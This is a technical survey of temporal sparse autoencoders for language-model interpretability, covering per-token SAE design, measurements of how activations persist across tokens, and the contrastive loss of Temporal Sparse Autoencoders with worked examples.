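# Sparse autoencoders that use the order of tokens in language-model activations

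## What a sparse autoencoder does, and why token order was left out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of features, in the hope that a person can say what each feature stands for. SAEs have been among the main tools of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models, since 2023. Standard SAEs process one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and ignore the tokens on either side. Since 2025, several research groups have built versions that use the order of tokens. They reason that much of what a model keeps track of, such as the subject of a passage or its language, lasts for many tokens, and that a method that treats each token separately is poorly suited to finding it. The papers call these versions "temporal", with "time" meaning position in the text.

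### Activations and the dictionary

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has one vector for every token. This vector is the token's activation, written $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. SAEs usually read the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. An activation is a list of 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small open models used throughout this literature.

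A single number in that list rarely has a meaning by itself. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm because only a few features are present at any one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if models work this way, there should be a set of directions such that a weighted sum of just a few of them rebuilds any given activation. Finding this set, the dictionary, is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did this for a one-layer model, decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features.

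An SAE learns its dictionary by trying to copy its input through a sparse intermediate step. With the token index added, the equations in Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) are

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f_t + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The output $f_t$ is the code for that token, and each entry of the code is a latent, which many papers also call a feature. A typical code has 16,384 entries. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value, to produce the reconstruction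 $\hat{x}_t$. The loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t) = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \beta\, S(f_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on codes with too much in them, and the last term is a small correction that brings back latents which have stopped firing altogether.

Training minimises this quantity over a large body of text. The reconstruction and sparsity terms for each token depend only on that token's activation, so one could shuffle all the model's activations and still train the same SAE.

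In a toy example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents: "biology passage" with direction (1, 0), "the word *the*" with direction (0, 1), and "noun" with direction (0, −1). The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction and the activation, and discards negative scores. Suppose the words "the cell" in a biology text have activations (2, 3) and (2, −3). The SAE encodes the first as biology 2, *the* 3, and the second as biology 2, noun 3. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the biology latent appears in both codes at the same value because the encoder computes it separately for each token and can't use the previous token's result. The two tokens use four active latents, while a code that could record "biology, 2" once for the pair would use three.

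If only one latent can be active per token, dropping the biology latent gives a squared error of 4 at each token, and dropping the word-specific latent gives 9. The autoencoder therefore keeps the word-specific latent at both tokens and loses the topic.

SAEs ignore token order partly because they descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s for natural images that did not form a sequence. Ignoring order is also reasonable because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into $x_t$. A per-token SAE can therefore learn a latent for "biology passage", as the toy one did, but training does not reward it for using the fact that the latent was active just before.

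### Deciding which latents stay on

The number of non-zero latents in a code is its L0. Early SAEs kept L0 low with an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks every value. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest values for each token. This is simple but rigid, because the start-of-text marker gets as many latents as a token that carries much more information.

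BatchTopK, the rule behind most of the SAEs in this literature, limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. From a batch of $n$ tokens it keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent values, so that tokens average $k$ active latents but individual tokens can have more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's code no longer depends on what else is in the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. Bussmann and colleagues found that the trained SAE activated a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK also reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B better than TopK did. During training, a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, but not on their order.

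A second refinement concerns the dictionary itself. Give an SAE more latents and it tends to break general ones into specific ones, because a single narrow latent is cheaper than a general latent plus a detail. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, traced one case in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words and names. In a 1,000-latent SAE the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent just for "Lily" had taken that case over. Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, requires the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, at several nested sizes $m$:

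$$\mathcal{L}(x_t) = \sum_{m} \big\| x_t - (W^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\, f_{t,\,0:m} + b_{\text{dec}}) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The early latents have to reconstruct every activation, which pushes them towards general concepts, while the later ones can specialise. This is still a per-token SAE. It sorts latents by how general they are, but a general latent, such as one for punctuation, need not stay active across successive tokens.

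### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers judge reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, computed as $1 - \text{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\text{Var}(x)$. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an FVE of 0.95 on Pythia-160M and 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents and $k = 20$.

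Probes test what information a code contains. A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that tries to read a label such as the language or topic of a text from the code. In the sparse version, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes, the probe may use only a handful of latents, so high accuracy means that the concept sits in a few latents and is not smeared across thousands. (Papers write $k$ for this number too. It has nothing to do with the $k$ of BatchTopK.)

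The autointerp score measures whether a latent has a meaning that can be put into words. A language model reads examples on which the latent fires, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which held-out texts will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. Bhalla and colleagues warn that both the description and the prediction are noisy and depend on the judging model. A high score also doesn't show that a dictionary captures anything about whole passages, because latents that each fire on one particular word are very easy to describe, and a dictionary full of them can score very well.

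### The complaint

In 2024, a commenter on an online forum for AI alignment research described what the per-token design might be missing. Someone asked to compress a pile of matrices, with one row per token, would soon notice that neighbouring rows resemble each other, the commenter argued, because text does not switch from English to Chinese and back from one token to the next. That person would be unlikely to compress each row separately, but an SAE does.

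The features people most want to find are often properties of a stretch of text, equally true at every position in it. A per-token sparsity penalty counts such a feature again at each position. For example, an SAE with $k = 20$ has an average of 4,000 slots for active latents across a 200-token passage. A topic latent that stays on throughout uses 200 of those slots, or 5 percent, to record a single fact. Ten such latents, for the language, genre, speaker and so on, would use half the slots. A code that could record the topic once and carry it forward would use one slot and free the other 199 for new information.

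The comment described the pressure to turn off a topic latent in terms of the L1 penalty, but there is also pressure under BatchTopK, which has no such penalty. The topic latent must still outrank other latents at every token to stay active. If its value is near the threshold, it will turn off at some tokens and on again at others while the topic stays the same. The commenter called the L1 version of this "spurious localization" and thought it explained the familiar problem of latents whose top examples all come from texts on one subject, but which fire at seemingly random points within those texts.

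The commenter proposed an SAE that uses information from earlier tokens. When a text switches from English to Cantonese, a latent would fire once, at the point where the switch becomes evident, and the decoder would carry that information forward. The codes would then list differences from what came before. The commenter had no definite architecture in mind and warned that an autoencoder able to compute across positions might become as hard to interpret as the model it was meant to explain. The L0 of such an SAE is also not quite comparable to the L0 of one that treats each token separately, because the topic latent fires only once but the decoder must still add the topic direction at all 200 tokens.

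The comment argued that an activation can be ambiguous on its own, with attention in a later layer settling what it means. Counting only the current position would treat the model as though it predicted each word from the previous word alone. This was meant to meet the objection that single positions are the right unit because the model's own layers read one activation vector directly. The argument seems right, but it shows only that looking back is legitimate. Experiments are needed to find out whether the freed slots would be useful.

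Large per-token dictionaries are public, so it is easy to check what they tend to contain. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is an open suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse their latents. Bhalla and colleagues use as their example latent 11795 of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which is described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". At layer 7 of the same model, Neuronpedia lists a similar latent for sentences that begin with "The". It is active on 0.523 percent of tokens, and its direction raises the model's scores for "The" and "the" as the next token. Another similar latent, at layer 15, is active on 0.181 percent of tokens. At the layer 7 rate, a latent like this is active on about one token in a 200-token passage, whereas a latent for the passage's topic is active on all 200.

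Bhalla and colleagues searched the descriptions of latents in a public Matryoshka SAE for the same model and found more than fifty for the word "the". That is a tiny share of the dictionary's more than 32,000 latents, and because they searched specifically for such latents, the count doesn't measure how much of the dictionary is word-level. It does show that splitting still occurs in a design meant to curb it.

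Latents like these have two possible explanations. The model may represent little beyond surface patterns, which the SAE recovers accurately. Or the model may represent richer things that the method is biased against finding, which Bhalla and colleagues think is more likely. Inspecting the latents can't show which explanation is right, because a per-token SAE could learn a latent for "The" in either case. To decide between them, we need evidence about the activations, or a different dictionary that finds something more.

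### From a comment to a line of papers

The idea that slowly changing signals carry high-level content is much older than SAEs. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trace it through slow feature analysis to papers by Földiák in 1991 and by Wiskott and Sejnowski in 2002. For language-model SAEs, two workshop papers followed the 2024 comment in 2025. *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, at ICML, was an early version of the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder (T-SAE), which trains a chosen group of latents to have similar activations on adjacent tokens. The NeurIPS workshop version of *Priors in Time* argued that SAEs assume independence across tokens and called for new designs without offering one. The full papers, by Bhalla and colleagues and by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), appeared within days of each other in November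 2025, and both were published at ICLR 2026. The full *Priors in Time* added a design, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a sparse remainder. *Crosscoding Through Time*, at ICML 2026, introduced temporal crosscoders, which use one sparse code for several positions. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues gave each latent a memory that fades at its own learned rate, and in September *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) changed the unit of analysis from the token to the chunk of text.

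## How much of an activation is carried over from earlier tokens

The main reason to build token order into an SAE is the claim that much of a language model's activation at one token repeats what was already in its activations at earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues measured this repetition across the text in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and argued that the per-token loss is poorly suited to such data. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, followed the repetition from layer to layer and looked for its cause. Both studies found substantial repetition, but the main reported figure depends heavily on the choice of chance baseline.

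### Intrinsic dimension and autocorrelation

Lubana and colleagues ran both models on passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They began with the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of separate directions in which they vary. To estimate it, they take the activations at position $t$ from $M$ different passages, scale each one to length 1, and compute the dot product of every pair, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The estimate is one over the average squared cosine:

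$$\hat{d}(t) = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2\right]^{-1},$$

where $x_t^{(i)}$ is the activation from passage $i$. If the activations spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/10 and the estimate is 10. If they all point the same way, the estimate is 1.

In both models the estimate rises steadily from about the 20th token to the 500th. It is in the hundreds for one model and around one hundred for the other. An estimate of 100 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.1 between activations from unrelated passages, and an estimate of 400 to a cosine of 0.05.

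As a control, Lubana and colleagues applied the same measurement to a stationary surrogate, a sequence whose statistics do not depend on position. They made it by shuffling the order of the activations within each passage, so that every position received a mixture of early and late ones. The estimate for the surrogate is nearly flat, as expected when all positions are statistically alike, so the control shows only that the estimator has no built-in upward trend.

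The rise in intrinsic dimension shows that activations from different passages grow less alike with position, as one would expect when each passage accumulates its own context. Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as growth in the number of concepts needed to explain an activation, but that doesn't follow. The estimate compares different passages at the same position, so it measures how varied the activations are across passages, not how many features each one contains. Suppose each of 500 passages had a single, different feature active at position $t$, and the features' directions were perpendicular. The intrinsic dimension would be 500, yet each activation would need only one latent. The estimate also doesn't remove whatever all passages have in common at a position. If that shared part shrinks as the text goes on, the estimate rises without any new features.

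The second measurement, autocorrelation, is the cosine similarity between the activation at one position and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier in the same passage. Lubana and colleagues found that the similarity at a given lag changes noticeably with position. They compared it with a surrogate that replaces each value with the average for its lag, which removes any dependence on position but keeps the average amount of overlap. The comparison therefore shows that the overlap between nearby activations varies along the text, but the third measurement is needed to find how large the overlap is.

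### Projecting an activation onto its past

Take the $w$ activations before position $t$. Their span is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding scaled copies of them. In three dimensions, two earlier activations span a plane, and the projection of $x_t$ onto the span is its shadow on that plane. Lubana and colleagues compute the projection $c_{t,w}$ for many passages and report the share of variance that survives it:

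$$\text{share}(t,w) = \frac{\sum_d \text{Var}(c_{t,w,d})}{\sum_d \text{Var}(x_{t,d})},$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the activation and the variance is across passages. With 500 tokens of context the share reaches up to 80 percent.

Some of that would happen by chance. A vector pointing in a random direction in $D$ dimensions has, on average, a fraction $w/D$ of its squared length in any fixed $w$-dimensional subspace. A span of 500 dimensions would therefore capture 22 percent of such a vector's squared length in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 12 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The measured share is far higher, and the gap is more striking for short contexts. The curves that Lubana and colleagues fit to the results for the two models give 71 to 76 percent at position 500, 55 to 59 percent at position 100, and about 35 percent at position 20, where chance would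 give 1 percent or less.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations from unrelated passages tend to vary along many of the same directions. If all of a model's activations lay in a 400-dimensional subspace, 500 activations from any text would normally span it and explain 100 percent of the variance. Real activations also vary along a long tail of minor directions, so the effect is weaker in practice, but intrinsic-dimension estimates of 100 to a few hundred suggest that it still matters. Lubana and colleagues plot one baseline for random directions and one for the first token. A baseline of 500 activations from a different passage would be more informative, because it would show how much of the 80 percent comes from what this passage established and how much from what activations have in common in any passage.

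The projection also chooses up to 500 coefficients after seeing $x_t$, so it measures how much of the activation one can rebuild from earlier activations, which is more than one could have predicted from them. Some overlap is built into the architecture, since attention adds weighted sums of transformed earlier activations to the current one. In TFA, Lubana and colleagues replace the free coefficients with the weights of a trained attention layer.

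### Overlap between positions, layer by layer

Cagnetta and Acevedo work with a simpler quantity that comes closer to asking what the activations share. For layer $\ell$ and a lag of $\tau$ tokens, they define the autocorrelation

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the last position in the passage and $\phi$ is the activation after subtracting the mean at that position and rescaling so that the average squared length is 1. The average runs over passages, and the value at lag 0 is 1.

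If each token were a one-hot vector, with a 1 at its vocabulary entry and 0 elsewhere, the dot product of two tokens would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if not. Its average would then be the probability that two tokens $\tau$ apart are the same. Subtracting the mean removes the matches that occur because some words are common. In deeper layers, features take the place of tokens, and a feature raises $c_\ell(\tau)$ when the model encodes it along the same direction at both positions.

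Because the full list of features in a real language model is unknown, Cagnetta and Acevedo first trained a small five-layer transformer on artificial sentences whose hidden structure they had designed. Each sentence has 32 tokens at the leaves of a binary tree. A root symbol produces a pair of symbols, each of those produces another pair, and so on for five levels. There are 32 symbols, each with eight possible pairs, and no two symbols at the same level share a pair, so the tokens fully determine the tree above them. The hidden symbols represent abstract content. A symbol just above the leaves governs two tokens, while one just below the root governs sixteen. The trained model's loss was within 0.033 nats per sentence of the best possible.

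They then fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from the 63 symbols in the tree. At position 3 in layer 2, the symbol above tokens 1 and 2 accounts for 49 percent of the activation's variance, and the current token accounts for 34 percent. At position 4 both account for almost none of it, and the symbol above tokens 1 to 4 accounts for 99 percent. The model processes tokens from left to right, so it can fully identify a hidden symbol only at the last token below it. It then keeps that symbol's code until the larger group of tokens around it is complete.

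This pattern predicts the shape of the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo use position 31 as the reference, where three completed symbols still apply. The model first encodes these symbols at positions 30, 28 and 24, so they should contribute up to lags of 1, 3 and 7 tokens. The measured curve for layer 4 has steps at those lags, falling by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

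The fitted codes for all 63 symbols, including the correlations between symbols, account for 55 to 95 percent of the layer 4 autocorrelation at lags of up to 7 tokens. The three completed symbols alone account for 74 to 83 percent at lags 4 to 7 and 32 to 52 percent at lags 1 to 3. Much of the rest at short lags, 30 to 44 percent of the total, comes from a part of the activation that no sum of single-symbol codes reproduces. Persistence therefore explains where the steps are and most of the autocorrelation at longer lags, but leaves a large part of it at short lags unexplained. These results come from one artificial grammar and one training run.

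The experiment also shows that activations can overlap without storing meaning. Before training, the transformer's layers already had a positive autocorrelation at every lag, from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Attention in an untrained model is almost uniform, so every position receives an average over mostly the same earlier tokens. Training removed this component, and the steps appeared one at a time, from short lags to long ones, as the model learned successive levels of the tree.

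### The same measurement in real models

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of activations on real text in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. At any given lag, the autocorrelation is larger in deeper layers, though the ordering is noisy in Pythia-160M. In the shallowest layers it disappears within a few tokens, while in the deepest it settles at a level that lasts over the whole context. This level vanished when they subtracted each passage's mean activation from its tokens. After this subtraction, the total autocorrelation grew only through the first half of the network before levelling off. The autocorrelation in real text thus has a constant part, which is the same at every token of a passage, and a part that fades with distance. Cagnetta and Acevedo do not dismiss the constant part as an artefact, since it may encode information that stays relevant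 throughout the passage.

They used public per-token SAEs to link the overlap to features. A latent's persistence is the average length of its runs of consecutive active tokens. For the 1,000 most often active latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B, mean persistence on the Pile grows from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 in the deeper layers. When they shuffled the tokens within each passage, which leaves the firing rates unchanged, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. The longer runs in the deeper layers therefore depend on token order and aren't explained by frequent firing.

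Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, mean persistence and total autocorrelation have a correlation of 0.86, which rises to 0.94 after subtracting the passage means. These correlations are weaker evidence of a relationship than they appear, because each layer supplies one data point and any two quantities that increase with depth will correlate highly. After the subtraction, both curves also flatten in the second half of the network, which is better evidence, although in Gemma-2-9B the subtraction did not bring the two closer together.

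In a final test, they took the 500 longest firing runs among the 400 most persistent latents, with at most two runs per latent. For each run, they erased the latent's direction from the activation at every token except the last, then recomputed the overlap with the last token. The table gives the percentage by which the overlap fell, as a range where results differed between the Pile and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

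| Model | One persistent latent | Three persistent latents | All active latents | One active, non-persistent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2–3.9 | 5.8–7.5 | 59–68 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.0–3.2 | 4.6–6.2 | 53 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 12–13 | 18–24 | 44–60 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4 | 4.4–5.6 | 64–68 | 0–0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3 | 10–20 | 66–68 | 0.1–0.2 |

This result follows mostly from arithmetic. Erasing a unit direction $w$ from $\phi_t$ changes its dot product with the last activation $\phi_e$ by exactly $-(\phi_t\cdot w)(\phi_e\cdot w)$. If a latent is active at both tokens, both factors will usually be positive, so the dot product falls. If the latent has stopped firing by the last token, the change will usually be near zero, as in the control. The model never runs on the edited activations, so the test doesn't show that anything downstream depends on the persistent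 latents.

A single latent out of thousands accounts for 3 to 13 percent of the overlap. Erasing every active latent leaves between a third and a little over half of the overlap, which lies in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Conclusions about persistence based only on SAE latents therefore leave out a substantial part of what one token shares with another.

### Reading the loss as a prior

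Lubana and colleagues argue that the ordinary SAE loss conflicts with data of this kind. Their argument extends one that Olshausen and Field made for sparse coding in 1997, and it treats training as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Suppose that a hidden code $f_t$ produced each activation, with the dictionary turning the code into a vector and random noise added on top. Given the activations, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the codes:

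$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) \;\propto\; P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid f_1,\dots,f_T)\; P(f_1,\dots,f_T).$$

The last factor is the prior, which describes how plausible a set of codes is before one sees any activations. Choosing the codes that make the whole expression largest is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. It amounts to minimising the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from token to token, then up to a scale factor and a constant the first term becomes the squared error $\sum_t \|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2$. The quantity to minimise is therefore

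$$\sum_t \|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2 \;-\; \log P(f_1,\dots,f_T).$$

The SAE loss, leaving out the small correction for dead latents, is $\sum_t \|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \beta\sum_t S(f_t)$. The two expressions match if $-\log P(f_1,\dots,f_T) = \beta\sum_t S(f_t)$ up to a constant. Taking exponentials gives

$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_t S(f_t)\Big) \;=\; \prod_t \exp\big(-\beta S(f_t)\big).$$

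The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior has one factor per token. The codes are therefore independent across tokens, and because every factor has the same form, they are also identically distributed (Proposition 4.1). For an SAE with an L1 penalty, each factor is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

To illustrate this independence, suppose a topic latent has the value 2 at two of four tokens. The penalty is the same whether the latent is on, on, off, off or on, off, on, off. The prior gives both patterns equal probability, although a topic is much less likely to stop and start on alternate words.

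TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no penalty term, so Lubana and colleagues add these SAEs' limits on L0 to the loss as constraints. Because each constraint is a sum over tokens, the prior again has one factor per token. Lubana and colleagues conclude that all these SAEs assume the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position, and they contrast this with the rise in intrinsic dimension.

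### When the budget is smaller than the surface

Proposition 4.2, in the longer preprint version of Lubana and colleagues' paper, describes what happens when an SAE is allowed too few active latents. For example, if activations fill a two-dimensional flat patch but only one latent can be active at a time, each reconstruction lies along a single latent's direction, and one line can't cover the patch. To keep the error low, the SAE needs many latents pointing in different directions, each reconstructing the thin strip of points closest to its line. A small, smooth change in the activation that crosses from one strip to the next then produces a code that shares no latents with the previous one.

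The general version replaces the patch with a smooth surface of local dimension $m$ and the single latent with a budget of $K$ active latents. To prove it by contradiction, suppose that the same $K$ latents were active everywhere in a neighbourhood. Because the decoder is linear, all the reconstructions would lie in a $K$-dimensional flat space. The data extend in $m$ directions, so if $m$ is larger than $K$, some points must lie off that space, which makes the error large. If the error is small, the set of active latents must therefore change somewhere in the neighbourhood. Lubana and colleagues illustrate this with a chat in which one speaker goes through the days of the week, whose activations might form such a surface. They suggest that dividing a surface among different sets of latents in this way causes general latents to split into narrow ones.

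The proposition is stated for $K \le m$ in the main text, but the proof covers only $K < m$. It can fail when $K = m$, because two latents are enough to represent a flat two-dimensional patch without switching. The proof also doesn't establish how close together the two points are. Very near any point, the activations barely differ, so one fixed set of latents leaves little extra error. Switching becomes necessary only across a region wide enough for that error to exceed the chosen tolerance.

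Most importantly, the intrinsic-dimension estimate does not measure $m$, which is a local dimension, the number of directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. The 500 passages with one feature each have an intrinsic dimension of 500 but a local dimension of zero, because they are isolated points. An estimate of 400 therefore does not show that 20 active latents per token are too few for an SAE.

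### Where the argument holds

Neighbouring codes can share a topic even when the prior treats them as independent, because an SAE computes each code from an activation that already contains context. The shuffling test by Cagnetta and Acevedo shows this in practice. The SAEs they used had no access to other positions, but still had longer runs in the real order than in the shuffled one. The derivation of Proposition 4.1 leaves out the encoder, which ties each code to its activation.

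The claim about a fixed number of concepts is also too strong for most current SAEs. The number of active latents can vary from token to token even if it is drawn from the same distribution at every position. Only TopK fixes the number for each token. With BatchTopK the distribution can be wide, as Bussmann and colleagues found, so if activations late in a text needed more latents, the SAE could use more there and fewer elsewhere. One could check this directly by counting the active latents of a trained BatchTopK SAE at positions 20 and 500.

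The argument still applies when a single activation gives only weak evidence about which latents should be active. An SAE must choose a few latents out of thousands, and many choices give nearly the same error. If a topic latent is close to the cut-off, a prior that favours keeping latents active from one token to the next could determine whether the SAE selects it.

Results from Cagnetta and Acevedo fit this account. In the layers they examined, 5 to 11 percent of a typical latent's firing runs are followed by a gap of exactly one token before the latent fires again. They suggest that these gaps occur when a barely active latent briefly drops out. Counting the runs on either side of such a gap as one raises a layer's mean persistence by 10 to 44 percent.

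A variant of their ablation test gave a similar result. They moved the reference to the token just after a run, where the latent was off, and erasing the latent's direction from the earlier tokens still reduced the overlap. The reduction was only about 0.4 percent in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 to 4 percent inside the run. It was 8 percent in Pythia-160M, compared with 12 to 13 percent, and about 4 percent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 7 percent. In Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, the activation still pointed partly along the latent's direction after the latent had turned off. Other features with overlapping directions could produce some of this effect, so it doesn't prove that the feature itself was still there.

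## Temporal Sparse Autoencoders: rewarding features that agree on adjacent tokens

A topic latent near the cut-off can drop out at one token and return at the next, although the topic has not changed. The Temporal Sparse Autoencoder (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues addresses this by changing only the training loss of an ordinary SAE. The loss compares each token's code with the previous token's code, and is lower when a chosen group of latents takes similar values at both. The T-SAE keeps the ordinary encoder and decoder design, so after training it encodes each token from that token's activation alone.

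The change is small and doesn't address one criticism of per-token SAEs, that a topic latent active for 200 tokens uses 200 slots of the sparsity budget. The new loss can only make the latent more likely to fill those slots.

### Slow variables and fast ones

The design rests on a simple model of how a person produces language. To choose the token $\tau_t$, the speaker draws on the tokens so far, on a set of high-level variables $h_t$, and on a set of low-level variables $l_t$:

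$$\tau_t = \phi(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{t-1},\, h_t,\, l_t).$$

Low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, depend on the particular word, while high-level variables, such as the topic or the speaker's intent, do not. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the property "discussion of plant biology" holds at every token, while "plural noun" holds only at words like "plants".

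Bhalla and colleagues then suppose that the language model's activation encodes both sets of variables, $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$, and that $g$ is invertible, so that one could in principle recover both from $x_t$. They add two assumptions. Temporal consistency means that $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two tokens of the same sequence. Hierarchy means that the high-level variables alone come close to the activation:

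$$\|g(h_t, 0) - x_t\| \le \epsilon.$$

Together, these assumptions imply that if $h$ is nearly the same at two positions, the two activations lie within about $2\epsilon$ of each other, because each lies within $\epsilon$ of what $h$ alone produces. Real activations overlap but still vary a good deal from word to word, so $\epsilon$ has to be large. The hierarchy assumption then amounts to little more than the claim that slow variables explain part of each activation.

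The model also assumes that slow features represent meaning and fast ones represent grammar. That is a reasonable first guess, but it has exceptions. A quotation or a block of code can last for many tokens without being a topic, and a passing mention of a vaccine carries meaning but lasts only a word or two. The training signal depends only on how long a property lasts, so a T-SAE should sort latents by duration. Experiments are needed to test whether the slow latents represent meaning.

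### The loss

The first 20 percent of the latents, about 3,300 out of 16,000, form the high-level group, and the other 80 percent form the low-level group. Writing $f_{t,\,0:h}$ for the high-level part of the code, the reconstruction loss has two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x_t) = \big\|x_t - (W^{\text{dec}}_{0:h} f_{t,\,0:h} + b_{\text{dec}})\big\|_2^2 + \big\|x_t - (W^{\text{dec}} f_t + b_{\text{dec}})\big\|_2^2.$$

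This is a Matryoshka loss with two nested sizes. The low-level latents appear only in the second error, where they reconstruct what the high-level latents don't. No term restricts how the low-level latents change from token to token.

The temporal part applies to the high-level group only. Call its code $z_t = f_{t,\,0:h}$. Training loads activations in adjacent pairs, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and shuffles the pairs so that each batch mixes $N$ of them from different places in the training text. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the code of the later token in pair $i$ and the code of the earlier token in pair $j$. The contrastive loss is

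$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

Each fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of a correct match. The first sum matches the code of each later token to its own predecessor among all the predecessors in the batch, and the second matches each predecessor to its successor. The full loss adds the reconstruction errors over the batch to $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$, with $\alpha = 1$ in the main experiments.

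Take a batch of two pairs, "the cell" from a biology text and "the court" from a legal judgment, and suppose that the high-level codes have these cosine similarities:

| | "the" (biology) | "the" (law) |
|---|---|---|
| "cell" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "court" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For "cell", the probability of the correct match is $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}) = 2.460/3.565 = 0.690$, and its negative logarithm is 0.371. For "court", the probability is $e^{0.7}/(e^{0.3}+e^{0.7}) = 0.599$, and its negative logarithm is 0.513. The average, 0.442, is the first half of the loss. The second half uses the columns. The probability of matching the biology "the" to "cell" is $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+e^{0.3}) = 0.646$. The probability of matching the legal "the" to "court" is the same, because the two similarities differ by 0.6 in both columns. Both negative logarithms are 0.437, so the total loss is 0.880. If each pair's codes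 were identical and shared nothing with the other pair, the loss would be 0.627, the lowest value possible with two pairs.

### Why the loss needs unrelated pairs

A simpler way to encourage consistency would be to penalise the squared distance $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2^2$. This penalty is zero when adjacent codes agree, but also when the high-level code is the same for every token of every text, which makes the code useless. Bhalla and colleagues call this smoothness collapse. The reconstruction loss discourages it, since a constant code can reconstruct only one vector, but the penalty still favours it.

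The unrelated pairs in the contrastive loss, usually called negatives, discourage the autoencoder from giving every token the same code. If every code in the example were identical, all four similarities would be 1, each correct match would have probability 1/2, and the loss would be $2\ln 2 = 1.386$, well above 0.880.

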